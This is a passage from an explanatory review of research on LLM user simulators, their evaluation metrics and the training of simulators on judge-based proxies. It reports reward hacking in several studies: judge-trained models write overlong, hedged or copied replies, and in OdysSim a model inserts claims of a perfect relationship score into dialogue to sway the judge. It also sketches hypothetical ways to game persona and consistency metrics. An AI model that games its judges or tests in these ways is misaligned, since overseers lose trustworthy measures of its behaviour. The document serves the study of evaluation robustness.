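The Generator in Jandaghi and colleagues' method is an LLM with 24 billion parameters. It receives five example conversations with their personas, then writes several candidate conversations for a new pair of speakers. It is prompted to write natural conversation that reflects the personas implicitly and doesn't copy them.

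The Critic is another set of LLM prompts. One filters out conversations that contradict a persona, and another filters out toxic ones. The rest compare the remaining candidates in pairs on qualities such as depth, coherence and likeability, and a majority vote decides the winner. The winners join the pool of examples for the next round, and the process runs for three rounds.

This is best-of-n selection with LLM judges as the proxy, so SPC and SPC-New are the only two of the ten corpora known to have been optimised for a quality score. The selection worked by one-sided standards. GPT-Score, an LLM evaluator, gave SPC 100 for coherence and PersonaChat 69, and two other LLM evaluators preferred SPC on every quality they rated.

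Human raters were also fooled. Jandaghi and colleagues showed them 200 pairs of conversations, each with one synthetic conversation and one from PersonaChat, and asked which were machine-made, with "both" and "neither" as options. After the third round, raters labelled only the synthetic conversation as machine-made in 8.8% of pairs, and only the human one in 35.2%. Agreement between raters was fairly low, but they clearly did not find PersonaChat more human.

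*EVAL4SIM* ranks the same corpus ninth out of ten. The two results are compatible because the excess agreement is visible only across many conversations. PersonaChat's players also wrote some stilted dialogue, which raters may have mistaken for a machine's.

A sample conversation that Jandaghi and colleagues published illustrates both of SPC's weaknesses. One speaker's persona is male, unsociable, fond of sweets and a jack of all trades. In the conversation he mentions none of this. He shares his partner's love of rock and roll, approves of every band she names, says that he loves skiing too and arranges a ski trip for the weekend. (The partner's sex is a guess for readability.)

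A search for his persona would find almost nothing in his turns, and many of his replies would probably count as entailment. SPC has the largest adherence gap in the study, and its curve is below the human one at every pool size, so the gap comes from too little persona signal. Bao and colleagues don't single out any corpus for revealing its personas too clearly, although they built the measure partly to detect that.

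The Generator-Critic prompts help explain the weak signal. They instructed the Generator to be implicit, and the Critic rejected only contradictions, so a conversation that ignored a persona could pass. For SPC-New, Jandaghi and colleagues also paired speakers whose personas shared several kinds of trait, expecting more engaging conversations. These pairings may have added to the agreement.

### Whether optimisation caused the gap

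The results for the eight prompted models show a gap between simulated and human conversation, but they cannot show that optimising a proxy caused it. Bao and colleagues did not train these models on any of the three measures. The models' original training as assistants may have made them agreeable, but the study did not compare them with versions that lacked that training. The prompt is another possible cause.

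SPC offers a slightly better test, because Jandaghi and colleagues also generated conversations without the judges of general quality. These conversations still scored 99 for coherence on GPT-Score, far above PersonaChat's 69, so the Generator could produce very coherent dialogue without those judges. The judges seem to have mattered more for other qualities such as depth, which scored 19 without them and 37 in the final corpus, though the final corpus had also been through more rounds.

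These are an LLM's ratings of coherence, not entailment rates. A direct test would measure entailment in the candidate conversations before and after selection, or in one model before and after training for coherence. Until someone runs such a test, *EVAL4SIM* supports the claim that simulators exceed the human rate of entailment, but it is only an inference that optimisation caused this.

### The standard is people playing a part

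PersonaChat's speakers probably revealed more about themselves than people usually do. Jandaghi and colleagues found evidence of this when they had a simple word-matching program pick the next message in a conversation. Giving the program the personas raised its accuracy from 18.7% to 36.9% on PersonaChat, but only from 19.9% to 26.2% on SPC. The researchers attribute the difference to PersonaChat's speakers copying words from their personas.

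Gemma 3 12B's adherence of 0.983 therefore means it reveals personas about as clearly as people acting them out. SPC's weaker signal might be closer to ordinary conversation, such as the social media replies that annotators for *BoB* almost never found related to a persona. The three additional human datasets don't show whether it is, because Bao and colleagues used them to check only the NLI labels.

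Task rules also shaped the human conversations in PersonaChat, where Zhang and colleagues limited messages to 15 words and paid a bonus for high-quality dialogues. Seven of the eight prompted models averaged more than 15 words per message, and all eight averaged at least 25 messages per conversation, compared with 15.6 in PersonaChat. Longer messages give the NLI model more material to match, and longer conversations give the search program more clues. These differences in length may account for some of the measured gap.

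Researchers working on telephone systems raised a similar objection to role-play long before LLMs. *A Method for Evaluating and Comparing User Simulations* (Williams, 2007) used real callers instead of paid subjects because paid subjects don't suffer when the system fails. PersonaChat's participants were also role-playing, and had no stake in whether they became friends.

### How to game a two-sided score

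Using *EVAL4SIM* as a training reward would be safer than rewarding raw entailment. But its scores are built from averages, and very different conversations can have the same average.

Take the invented human shares from earlier, 20% entailment, 70% neutral and 10% contradiction, which have an average coherence of 0.55. A simulator with 10% entailment, 90% neutral and no contradiction has the same average:

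0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.5 + 0 × 0 = 0.55

This simulator never disagrees with anyone, but its coherence score is perfect. A simulator with 55% entailment and 45% contradiction also gets a perfect score, though it alternates between echoing and denying what its partner said.

Errors in different parts of the naturalness score can also cancel out. Suppose a simulator has a coherence of 0.605, which is 0.05 above the human value. This adds 0.03 to the raw score under the original weights. If the simulator also contradicts its persona in 16.7% of comparisons, instead of the human 1.7%, it loses the same 0.03 and appears perfectly natural.

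The adherence measure uses a whole curve, so it is harder to satisfy, but a crude strategy could still score well. A simulator could recite its full persona in half of its conversations and never hint at it in the rest. The search program would nearly always find the first half and, in a large pool, almost never find the others, so the curve would be fairly flat at about 0.5. The human curve averages 0.51 over the range of pool sizes. By a rough calculation, the simulator's adherence would probably exceed 0.9, although none of its conversations would resemble a human one.

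Schatzmann, Georgila and Young described the same weakness two decades earlier in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2005). If real calls last n turns on average, a simulated caller can get a perfect score for length by hanging up after n turns. They recommended using many measures, so that a developer could not easily train a simulator to satisfy them all, and warned that even identical statistics do not guarantee realistic dialogue.

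Researchers tested three simulators against 697 calls to four travel-booking systems. Each simulator had learned from those calls which type of action a user takes next, such as giving a destination. They compared the spread of each statistic as well as its average, and used the differences between the four real systems to judge how much variation was normal. The best simulator's average call length was within two turns of the human average, but all three simulators produced calls that varied too little in length. The two better simulators also reached their goals more often than real callers and took longer to do so, perhaps because real callers hang up when progress is slow.

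### Comparing whole distributions

Williams proposed a score that the hang-up trick would not satisfy. It takes some number for each dialogue, such as its length or how well it went, and compares how the numbers are distributed in real and simulated dialogues. Let F₀(x) be the share of real dialogues with a value below x, and F₁(x) the same share for simulated ones, with ties counting half. The normalised Cramér-von Mises divergence is:

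D = α √ Σ [F₀(xᵢ) − F₁(xᵢ)]²

The sum runs over the real dialogues, and α scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. If real lengths vary smoothly and a simulated caller always hangs up at the median length, F₁ jumps from 0 to 1 at the median while F₀ rises gradually. The divergence is then about 0.5, even if the average simulated length matches the real average. Applied to the coherence of each conversation, the same formula would detect a simulator whose conversations were all equally coherent.

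Williams tested the method on 468 calls to a voice-operated telephone directory at AT&T. Each call earned 20 points for reaching the right person and lost a point for every turn the system took. A hand-written simulated caller who was always patient and cooperative, and whom the system never misheard, had a divergence of 0.36 from a set of real calls. A simulated caller modelled on other real calls, with realistic recognition errors, had a divergence of 0.067.

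He also compared the two sets of real calls with each other and got a divergence of 0.098. The best simulator was therefore as close to the real calls as another sample of real calls was, so a lower divergence would have meant little. Comparing two halves of PersonaChat would similarly show how far below 1 an *EVAL4SIM* score has to fall before it indicates a real difference.

Pietquin and Hastie (2012), in *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations*, judged more than a dozen such measures against eight requirements and found none that met them all. The Cramér-von Mises divergence came close but ignores the order of events, so a simulator could score well with unrealistic dialogues. Using KL divergence to compare how often different actions occur has the same problem, because shuffling a conversation's turns doesn't change those frequencies.

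One remedy is to compare behaviour separately in each context. SUPER, another measure in the survey, deducts a point when a simulator does something real users never do in that context, or never does something they do. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (2024) suggests comparing the distributions of user actions that follow each type of system action. For PersonaChat, this could mean calculating the NLI shares separately for replies to questions, jokes and bad news.

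Recent work on LLM simulators has returned to distribution-based scores. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) measures overlap, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share nothing. It falls if a simulator does something too often or too rarely. The overlap between the 20/70/10 and 10/90/0 shares is 0.8, so it detects the difference that average coherence misses. On the real labels, SPC-New has an overlap of about 0.70 with PersonaChat, and Qwen3 30B has about 0.92.

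Even a perfect overlap could be the result of gaming. An NLI model labels most unrelated sentences as neutral, so a simulator could match PersonaChat's 79.6% by changing the subject in four turns out of five. Another simulator could replay conversations memorised from PersonaChat and match the human corpus on all three of *EVAL4SIM*'s measures without simulating anyone new. Testing on personas and partners that the developer has never seen would expose the replayed conversations, but detecting the changes of subject requires a measure of whether each reply makes sense.

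## Training simulators to stay consistent with their persona

Bao and colleagues only measured simulators, but Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues trained them on a proxy by rewarding them for staying in character. They presented this work in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. It is probably the strongest case for optimising a conversational proxy, because the behaviour they wanted to remove is clearly unlike that of people.

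### Patients cured in one turn

An LLM playing a patient with depression may become cheerful after a single exchange with the therapist, and one playing a high-school student may suddenly reason like a postgraduate researcher. Researchers call it "persona drift" when a model departs from its assigned character. Abdulhai and colleagues link it to the training that makes assistants helpful and cheerful, which makes it harder for them to play someone depressed or disagreeable. Drift also makes reward hacking possible. In earlier work on training LLM teachers, the simulated student was easily persuaded to switch to a learning style that was easier to teach.

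Practitioners have similar complaints. Counsellors who practised on the simulated patients in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) found them too ready to change and wanted more resistance and ambivalence. *PatientAct* (2026) counts resolving a core issue within one session as a sign of an artificial client. Teachers interviewed for *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found that simulated students all used language too complex for real learners. Drift therefore makes a simulator less like the people it simulates, and some pressure towards consistency could correct this.

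### Three measures of consistency

All three measures use an LLM judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. J(x, y) is 1 if the judge rates texts x and y as consistent and 0 otherwise.

Prompt-to-line consistency compares each of the simulator's T lines, r₁ to r_T, with the persona prompt P:

C = (1/T) Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

The judge evaluates each line without the rest of the conversation. It must label the line consistent or inconsistent, whereas the NLI models used for earlier persona rewards could also label a line neutral.

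Line-to-line consistency compares each line with everything the simulator said before it:

C = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ), for t from 2 to T and i < t

Because the score is a minimum, a line scores 0 if it conflicts with any earlier line. If a patient says she lives alone and later complains about her flatmate, the complaint would score 0.

For question-and-answer consistency, the judge writes K multiple-choice questions about the persona (five in these experiments), each with a correct answer aₖ. The simulator answers them at every turn t, giving answers âₜₖ:

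C = (1/TK) Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ)

The simulator has the persona in its prompt when it answers, so a high score shows that the simulator can still find the right answer there, which is easier than expressing the persona in conversation.

Line-to-line consistency was a poor measure of whether a model stayed consistent with its persona. As conversations by the Llama and Mistral models grew longer, their prompt-to-line scores fell while their line-to-line scores rose. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that lines that have drifted from the persona tend to be consistent with each other. They chose prompt-to-line consistency as the reward because it matched human judgments well and took little compute.

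### Training and results

The simulator was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It learned to play three roles: a chat partner with a detailed life story, a student with one of 27 learning styles, and a patient with one of 100 mental health conditions. A second LLM played the other chat partner in the first case, the teacher in the second and the therapist in the third.

Training began with SFT on about 39,000 lines of dialogue, all written by LLMs. Unlike the SFT on human turns by Naous and colleagues, this stage could not teach the simulator how people talk. The researchers then applied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the model. The simulator generated whole conversations and received a reward for each line. For comparison, they also tried Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from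 a fixed set of lines labelled as desirable or undesirable.

These are the average prompt-to-line scores from the paper's table comparing the methods:

| | Open conversation | Education | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.619 | 0.824 | 0.657 |
| SFT | 0.980 | 0.826 | 0.561 |
| SFT, then KTO | 0.968 | 0.585 | 0.339 |
| SFT, then PPO | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.904 |

PPO improved consistency over the original model by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% in education and 37.6% in mental health. Abdulhai and colleagues summarise this as reducing inconsistency by over 55%, but by the figures in their table, the share of inconsistent lines fell by more than that, by 95%, 97% and 72% respectively.

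Reinforcement learning added almost nothing in open conversation, where SFT alone reached a consistency score of 0.980, but it made a large difference for simulated students and patients. In mental health conversations, SFT and KTO both left the simulator less consistent than the original model. Simulators trained with PPO also stayed more consistent in long conversations. At 60 lines, simulated patients scored 0.877 after PPO, compared with 0.571 for the original model and 0.170 after KTO.

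The same judge supplied the reward and scored the results, so these gains show that training raised the proxy. The researchers say human ratings of the trained simulators support the improvement, but they don't report those ratings separately. The more recent *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) also reuses some of its reward criteria for evaluation, though it checks 500 samples per measure against human judgment.

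### How well the judge matches people

To validate the measures, thirty annotators rated lines for consistency on a scale of 1 to 6, and the researchers counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent. In the paper's agreement tables, the judge agreed with people 80.0% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 72.9% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.552 between judge and people and 0.303 between people. The paper's text gives lower averages of 76.7% and 69.2% for agreement and 0.400 and 0.063 for kappa, and doesn't explain the difference.

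In both sets of figures, the judge agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. This can happen if the judge's verdicts are close to the typical opinion and individual opinions vary widely. But people's ratings are a weak check on the judge when people disagree this much about what counts as consistent.

In some of the published sample conversations, the judge's answers contradicted its own explanations. For students, the judge had to answer "yes" if a line contradicted the persona and "no" if it didn't. In one conversation, it explained three times that the student's line fitted the persona but answered "yes" each time, so those lines counted as inconsistent and the conversation scored 0.4. In another, it answered "no" twice while explaining that the line did contradict the persona, and the conversation scored a perfect 1.0. A few samples can't show how common this mistake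 is, but some of the improvement in education may have come from avoiding lines that the judge mislabelled.

### What a perfect score allows

A simulator could in principle get a perfect score by repeating one safe sentence. Suppose a simulated patient answers every question with "I don't know, it's been a hard few weeks." If the judge accepts this line once, it should accept it every time, because it scores prompt-to-line consistency without access to the earlier lines. The sentence doesn't contradict itself, so line-to-line consistency is perfect too. The simulator can answer the multiple-choice questions directly from the persona in its prompt. This argument is based on the formulas, and Abdulhai and colleagues do not report that any trained simulator behaved this way.

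However, their sample conversations make the argument more plausible. A chat partner from West Virginia said nearly the same sentence about the parks and trails around Duluth three times in a row. The judge marked down all three lines, but only because Duluth was the wrong place. Another conversation scored 1.0 although three of the speaker's five lines began with "As a social justice advocate" or "As a first-generation college student", and the other two thanked her partner for his interest in her story. These samples appear to come from the training dialogues, so they show what the judge accepts rather than what training produced.

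Consistency can look mechanical. In *PersonaArena* (2026), a character takes a leather notebook from his pocket in round after round, which a comment describes as "surface consistency" that adds little new reasoning. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) penalises replies that are too similar to the character's earlier ones. The total reward is the lowest of the scores for format, length and diversity, so good format and length scores can't make up for a repetitive reply.

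Selecting for stability could also exaggerate personas. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) simulated students with different degrees of ADHD and found that the moderate profiles were the least stable. A developer who kept only the most stable personas might lose the borderline cases, which are common among real students.

Abdulhai and colleagues emphasise that real people change their minds and adapt to the conversation, and acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified shifts. One of their simulated patients, Henry, is a construction manager who hides his feelings behind humour. He begins by dismissing "therapy-nonsense", but in his fifth reply he admits he is afraid people will discover that he is less put together than he pretends. The judge marked this admission as inconsistent with his persona.

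Henry's admission could be progress or drift, depending on how quickly real patients like him open up. The judge can't tell which, since it doesn't see the therapist's questions that led to the admission. *SPASM* (2026) has a similar problem. It asks a simulated client about concerns, emotions and motivation during the conversation and measures how far the answers have moved from those given beforehand, so a client who felt a little better after talking would count as having drifted.

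### An independent test

*PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these consistency-trained models alongside seven other kinds of simulated person and 63 real people. An LLM interviewer asked each 50 questions. The first ten covered basic facts such as year of birth and number of children, and the rest followed up on earlier answers. The interviewer then repeated the first ten.

| | People | Consistency-trained model |
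|---|---|---|
| Answers that contradict nothing said earlier | 94% | 96% |
| Answers that address the question | 86% | 20% |
| Repeated questions answered the same way | 94% | 14% |

The trained model contradicted itself slightly less than people did, but mainly because it rarely gave a proper answer. An irrelevant or evasive reply contains little for a later reply to contradict. Kim and colleagues therefore combine the first two measures using the harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. On this score, people averaged 0.90 and the trained model 0.31.

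The test doesn't show that consistency training caused the evasiveness. Kim and colleagues did not interview the original Llama model, which might have been just as evasive. Five of the other systems ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model, so comparing them with an 8-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about training methods. The researchers also used only ten personas per system, and a probing interview is unlike the conversations the model learned from. But the result confirms that avoiding contradictions is not enough to make a simulator a believable respondent.

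In the interviews, about 6% of people's answers involved a contradiction, compared with 2% or 3% for several of the simulated groups.

### Whether training made the simulators more human

Abdulhai and colleagues did not compare their trained simulators' conversations with those of real patients, students or chat partners. They did check that training had not damaged the model's general ability to follow instructions, and they had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rate ten conversations per role. Simulated patients scored only 40% for adaptivity, compared with 72% for chat partners. Without ratings of the original model, it is unclear whether training made the patients less adaptive.

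A consistency reward would do no harm if the judge rejected only the sudden cures. The risk arises because the judge also rejects lines like Henry's, which a real patient might say.

The share of real people's lines that the judge would accept is unknown, and it would help settle the matter. The patient simulator's score rose from 0.657 to 0.904 with training, and the midpoint is about 0.78. If the judge would accept more than 78% of real patients' lines, training brought the simulator's average closer to the human one. If it would accept fewer, training overshot the human average and left the simulator further from it than before. The thresholds are 80% for chat partners and 91% for students. Researchers could find the human figure by writing a persona for each speaker in a set of real transcripts and running the same judge on their lines.

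Training probably helped the simulated patients on this measure, since few real patients recover from depression during a conversation. The case is weaker for students, because the original model already scored 0.824 and the judge sometimes confused its own labels. The case for chat partners is somewhere in between, because their original simulator made some plainly wrong claims, such as a man from Wisconsin saying he came from the Pacific Northwest, but the judge also gave full marks to replies that recited the persona.

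More recent work suggests that a simulator can stay in character and still seem human. In a small blind study for *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators judged simulated users with built-in flaws to be human 72% of the time, compared with 75% for real users and 66% for simulated users without the flaws. The simulated users with flaws were also rated close to real users for staying in role. These simulators had not received consistency training, so the study shows only that the two qualities are compatible.

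Consistency scores can also help compare ways of describing a persona. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how well a simulator's answers to a personality questionnaire matched its behaviour in invented situations. Across 75 public figures and fictional characters, this measure ranked the ways of describing a persona in the same order as a comparison with personality ratings from an online community, but they warn that it does not establish human fidelity. Training for consistency may therefore need a separate reward for sounding human. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, rewarding simulators for naturalness as well as for keeping to their task.

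## Language-model judges as reward: replies that grow too long or collapse

The judge in Abdulhai's experiments compared each line with a persona. A judge can instead compare it with what a real person said at that point in the conversation, which seems a more direct measure of human-likeness. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model on this kind of reward in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. Its scores rose throughout training, but people who compared its replies with the real ones never chose the model's.

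### Predicting the next line

In next-turn prediction, a model reads a conversation up to some point and writes what the next speaker will say. Gandhi and colleagues used a dataset of short dialogues about daily life, work and school. They cut each dialogue at every turn, which produced 76,052 examples from 11,118 training dialogues.

The dataset, *DailyDialog* (2017), comes from websites where learners of English practise conversation. People wrote the dialogues, but the language is more formal than in social media messages. The human standard in this experiment is therefore closer to a language textbook than to people chatting.

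Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Alibaba with 3 billion parameters, in four ways. The reward was either a judge's score or the log-probability of the real reply, and the model either wrote out its reasoning before replying or replied directly.

A second copy of the same model acted as judge, scoring each reply from 0 to 1 on semantic similarity (whether it had the same meaning and intent as the real reply) and on information completeness (whether it included all the relevant information in the real reply). The reward was the sum of the two scores. The researchers trained the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that generates several replies to the same conversation, here 16, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They also applied a weak KL penalty, with a weight given as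 0.001 in the paper's text and 0.01 in its table of settings.

### How well the judge agreed with people

Before training, Gandhi and colleagues compared possible judges with human annotations of 50 samples for four qualities: intentionality, style, semantic similarity and information completeness. Even after much work on its prompt, the strongest judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with the annotators at only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style. The correlation was above 0.5 for the other two qualities, so the researchers kept only those. The resulting reward concerned only the content of a reply and did not directly favour saying things the way a person would.

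Claude was too expensive to use as the training judge. The researchers chose the small Qwen model because its scores correlated with Claude's at above 0.5 on 100 samples, but they don't report how well Qwen's scores agree with people's. If people and Claude correlate at 0.5, and Claude and Qwen correlate at 0.5, the correlation between people and Qwen could be anything from −0.5 to 1. It is probably positive, since all three were judging the same quality.

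The checks also used ordinary dialogue, so they could not show how the judge would score the strange replies that training might produce. Extremal Goodhart becomes a risk with those replies.

### Training reasoning on real replies

Without reasoning, training on log-probability is just SFT: the model learns to give real replies a higher probability. Reasoning complicates this, because the probability of a reply then depends on what the model has written beforehand. If x is the conversation, y the real reply and z a passage of reasoning, then

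p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x, z)

The sum runs over every passage the model might write, which is far too many to calculate. Gandhi and colleagues instead maximise a quantity that they can estimate from a few samples and that never exceeds the true log-probability:

log p(y|x) ≥ E_z[log p(y|x, z)]

This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Suppose the model writes one of two thoughts equally often. After the first, it gives the real reply a probability of 0.4, and after the second, 0.1. The overall probability is 0.25, and its logarithm is −1.39, while the average of the two logarithms is −1.61. Raising the average of the logarithms therefore raises the lowest value that the logarithm of the overall probability can take.

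The direction in which training changes the model (the gradient) has two parts:

E_z[∇ log p(y|x, z)] + E_z[(log p(y|x, z) − b) ∇ log p(z|x)]

The first part is SFT on the real reply, given the reasoning. The second is reinforcement learning on the reasoning, with the log-probability of the real reply as the reward. The baseline b is the average reward for the group of sampled thoughts. In the example b is −1.61, so the first thought becomes more likely because its reward is 0.69 above the baseline, and the second becomes less likely because its reward is 0.69 below.

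This training uses no judge and, as with perplexity, the score depends only on what people wrote. Gandhi and colleagues call the reasoning a latent variable, an unobserved step that helps explain the data. They had to remove the KL penalty because stronger penalties made the training collapse.

### Higher scores and worse replies

The table shows the results. The last column gives how often people preferred the model's reply to the real one.

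| | Final judge reward | Log-probability of real replies | Wins against real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge reward, no reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge reward, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| SFT | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability, with reasoning | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The log-probabilities appear to be averages per token, since whole replies would have much lower values. If so, the original model gives each token of a real reply a typical probability of about 3%, the best model about 29%, and the model trained on judge scores with reasoning about one in 27,000. That last model's log-probability of −10.2 is not much better than the −11.9 or so expected from guessing at random among the roughly 150,000 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary.

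That last result may exaggerate the damage. If Gandhi and colleagues scored each real reply after a single sampled passage of reasoning, as they do in training, the figure is a lower bound. Once a model's reasoning has settled on one reply, the model gives almost no probability to any other, even if different reasoning would have led to a different reply. By the same argument, −1.24 is a cautious estimate for the model trained on log-probability.

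For the human comparison, the researchers generated 100 replies with each model. Two annotators saw each reply beside the real one, in random order and without labels, and either chose the more natural and appropriate reply or called a tie. A model whose replies were as good as the real ones would win about half the time, and both models trained on log-probability came close to that rate.

The difference between those two models is too small to show that reasoning helped. With 200 judgements per model, and a tie apparently counting as half a win, 49.75% and 47.25% are five judgements apart. In one example from Gandhi and colleagues, a child is ill and the model with reasoning has the mother say, "I'll call the doctor. Don't worry. I'll stay home with you today", whereas the SFT model has her suggest that the child go to the doctor. In another, a speaker's cat has run away and the SFT model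 asks where it went, which the speaker has already answered. These examples were selected, so they show what kind of improvement is possible but not how common it is.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in tasks without a checkable answer, the reasoning of models trained with log-probability as the reward stayed very short, and from then on training largely followed supervised fine-tuning. Log-probability was still the only kind of reward in that study that worked well in every setting.

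### Whether the test favours log-probability training

Two of the models were trained on the log-probability reported in the middle column. Their higher values there mainly show that training worked, although the test used dialogues they had not seen.

Log-probability also heavily penalises models that have lost variety, even if their replies are good. A simulator that always gave the same excellent, human-sounding reply to a given conversation would have a very low log-probability on real replies, because people usually say something different. Reward maximisation narrows a model's output in this way, so the falls to −4.4 and −10.2 do not by themselves show that the judge-trained models wrote bad replies.

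The win rates are the independent check, because none of the models trained on the annotators' choices and the annotators compared the replies themselves rather than probabilities. The original model is the most useful comparison because it had no training on these dialogues either. It won 36.5% of the time, while the judge-trained models never won, which is convincing even with 100 samples. They had become worse than the assistant they started from.

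The win rates compare one reply at a time, so they would not reveal a model that gave everyone the same pleasant answer. The annotators also judged which reply was more appropriate, which is slightly different from judging which one a person wrote. The models trained on log-probability had learned DailyDialog's style, which may have helped them against real replies in that style.

### Exploits and failed patches

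The judge-trained models raised their scores in several ways. They wrote excessively long replies, reaffirmed details of the conversation for no reason, asked needless clarifying questions, and copied recent turns word for word. Some put several alternative replies in parentheses, so that one of them might match what the person had said. In one published example, the model without reasoning produces a long monologue of tangential worries, while the model with reasoning is extremely polite and agrees repeatedly.

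Most of these make sense given what the judge measured. A model generates its reply without access to the person's real one, so a reply that covers many possibilities is more likely to contain the right information than a single remark. The completeness score had no penalty for including too much. Copying the previous turn probably helped with similarity, because a real reply usually stays on the same subject.

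Gandhi and colleagues tried to block the exploits as they appeared. Better filtering of the dialogue stopped some of the simpler ones. They also added a reward based on length, but this led to other exploits, which they don't describe. They report trying many rubrics too, and the models usually ended up exploiting them.

The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that a stronger judge would help. But the model had learned those tricks by training against Qwen, and training against Claude would reward any tricks that worked on Claude. Gandhi and colleagues did not run that experiment because of the cost.

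The complete failure may not carry over to better set-ups. A 3-billion-parameter judge is very weak by current standards, and it was the same model as the one being trained, so the two probably shared biases. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later used a similarity reward with a 397-billion-parameter judge, a length penalty, and a simulator that had already learned from real replies. People picked the simulator's messages over the real user's about half the time, so rewards of this kind do not always ruin a simulator.

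### OdysSim's two stages of training

Larger models and better judges did not prevent reward hacking in OdysSim, a Carnegie Mellon University project to build a general simulator of human behaviour (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, *ODYSSIM*, 2026). The researchers first collected 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, including chat logs, Reddit threads, film scripts, arguments before the US Supreme Court and some dialogue written by LLMs. Where a dataset had no description of the speakers, an LLM wrote one from the first 60% of the conversation.

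The first stage, which Zhou and colleagues call midtraining, teaches a base model, one not yet trained as an assistant, to predict this text. In logs of people talking to AI systems, the model learns to predict the person's side. The objective is the same as in SFT, so the model has no judge to exploit at this stage.

Midtraining brought the model's style close to people's, though its replies were slightly shorter and less often contained an em dash. On 1,100 test prompts, the median reply had 23 words for humans, 18 for the midtrained model, 83 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 116 for a small Qwen assistant. Em dashes appeared in about 2% of human replies, 0.5% of the midtrained model's, 41% of GPT-5.5's and 78% of the Qwen assistant's.

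The second stage uses reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate expert model for each of 23 benchmark tasks, such as negotiating or writing an email as a particular person. Each expert started from Qwen3-8B-Instruct, an assistant with 8 billion parameters, and trained without a KL penalty. The experts then wrote eight replies to each training prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the midtrained model on 58,702 of the kept replies.

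This raised the model's average benchmark score from 41.1 to 64.6, close to GPT-5.5's 65.2. But for tasks that used an LLM judge, the same judge set-up produced both the training rewards and the final scores. The default judge was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model.

HumT, a measure from outside the benchmark, fell slightly as benchmark scores rose. It uses the older language model GPT-2 to estimate how much more likely a text is to follow an introduction that refers to a person than one that refers to a thing. The midtrained model scored 13.4 and the final model 11.9, while Qwen3-8B-Instruct scored 4.2. HumT is itself a crude proxy, but the result suggests that most of the change in style came from training the model to predict human text, and that the later training, which raised benchmark scores a lot, added nothing to it. The final model also did well as a stand-in customer in tests of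 AI agents, a setting absent from its training.

### Dialogue addressed to the judge

One of the tasks was Sotopia, in which two LLM characters with private goals talk to each other. For example, one might want to sell something and the other to buy it at a low price. An LLM judge scores each character on seven dimensions, including whether it achieved its goal, how the relationship changed, whether it kept its secrets and how believable it was.

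In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) had already found that the gap between GPT-4's ratings and people's grew as they trained a model on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly for achieving the character's goal. On a set of hard scenarios, GPT-4 gave the trained 7-billion-parameter model 5.71 out of 10, close to the 5.89 it gave characters played by GPT-4, but human raters gave them 4.29 and 5.25. GPT-4 thus overrated the trained model by 1.42 points and the GPT-4 characters by 0.64.

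Human raters still considered the trained model much more believable than the original, and better at maintaining relationships. The proxy was roughly right about the direction of change but overstated the improvement.

The expert in OdysSim used a cruder method. It inserted statements about the evaluation into the conversation, such as a claim that the relationship score should be perfect, without doing anything to improve the relationship. A person haggling over a price would be very unlikely to do this. Zhou and colleagues detected it in roughly 20% to 25% of cases.

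The training method may have made this trick easier to find. For Sotopia, Zhou and colleagues used verbal feedback, a technique from the same team's earlier paper, *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The judge writes a critique as well as a score, the model tries again with the critique in its prompt, and training reinforces whichever attempts score best. Once trained, the model no longer receives critiques.

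Some of the published critiques refer explicitly to the scoring. In one scenario, a seller needs at least $17.30 from a buyer named Samuel, and the critique describes what "a +4/+5 outcome" for the relationship would include, such as acknowledging Samuel's integrity. A model that reads this just before writing its second attempt might use some of the scoring language in the dialogue. This is a guess, since neither paper compares how often the exploit appears with and without critiques.

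In Sun's experiments, verbal feedback also largely preserved characters' ability to keep secrets, which declined over the course of training with ordinary GRPO. A combined score can rise while one of its minor components falls, and a written critique can identify that loss.

To stop the statements about scores, Zhou and colleagues added an LLM that penalised the expert whenever it detected one. The detected rate fell to nearly zero. But the detector is a new proxy, and the low rate means only that the expert stopped doing what the detector could recognise. A character who kept announcing that the friendship had never been stronger might influence the judge in the same way without mentioning a score. The researchers don't report a human check for subtler versions.

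### Replies with nothing to mark wrong

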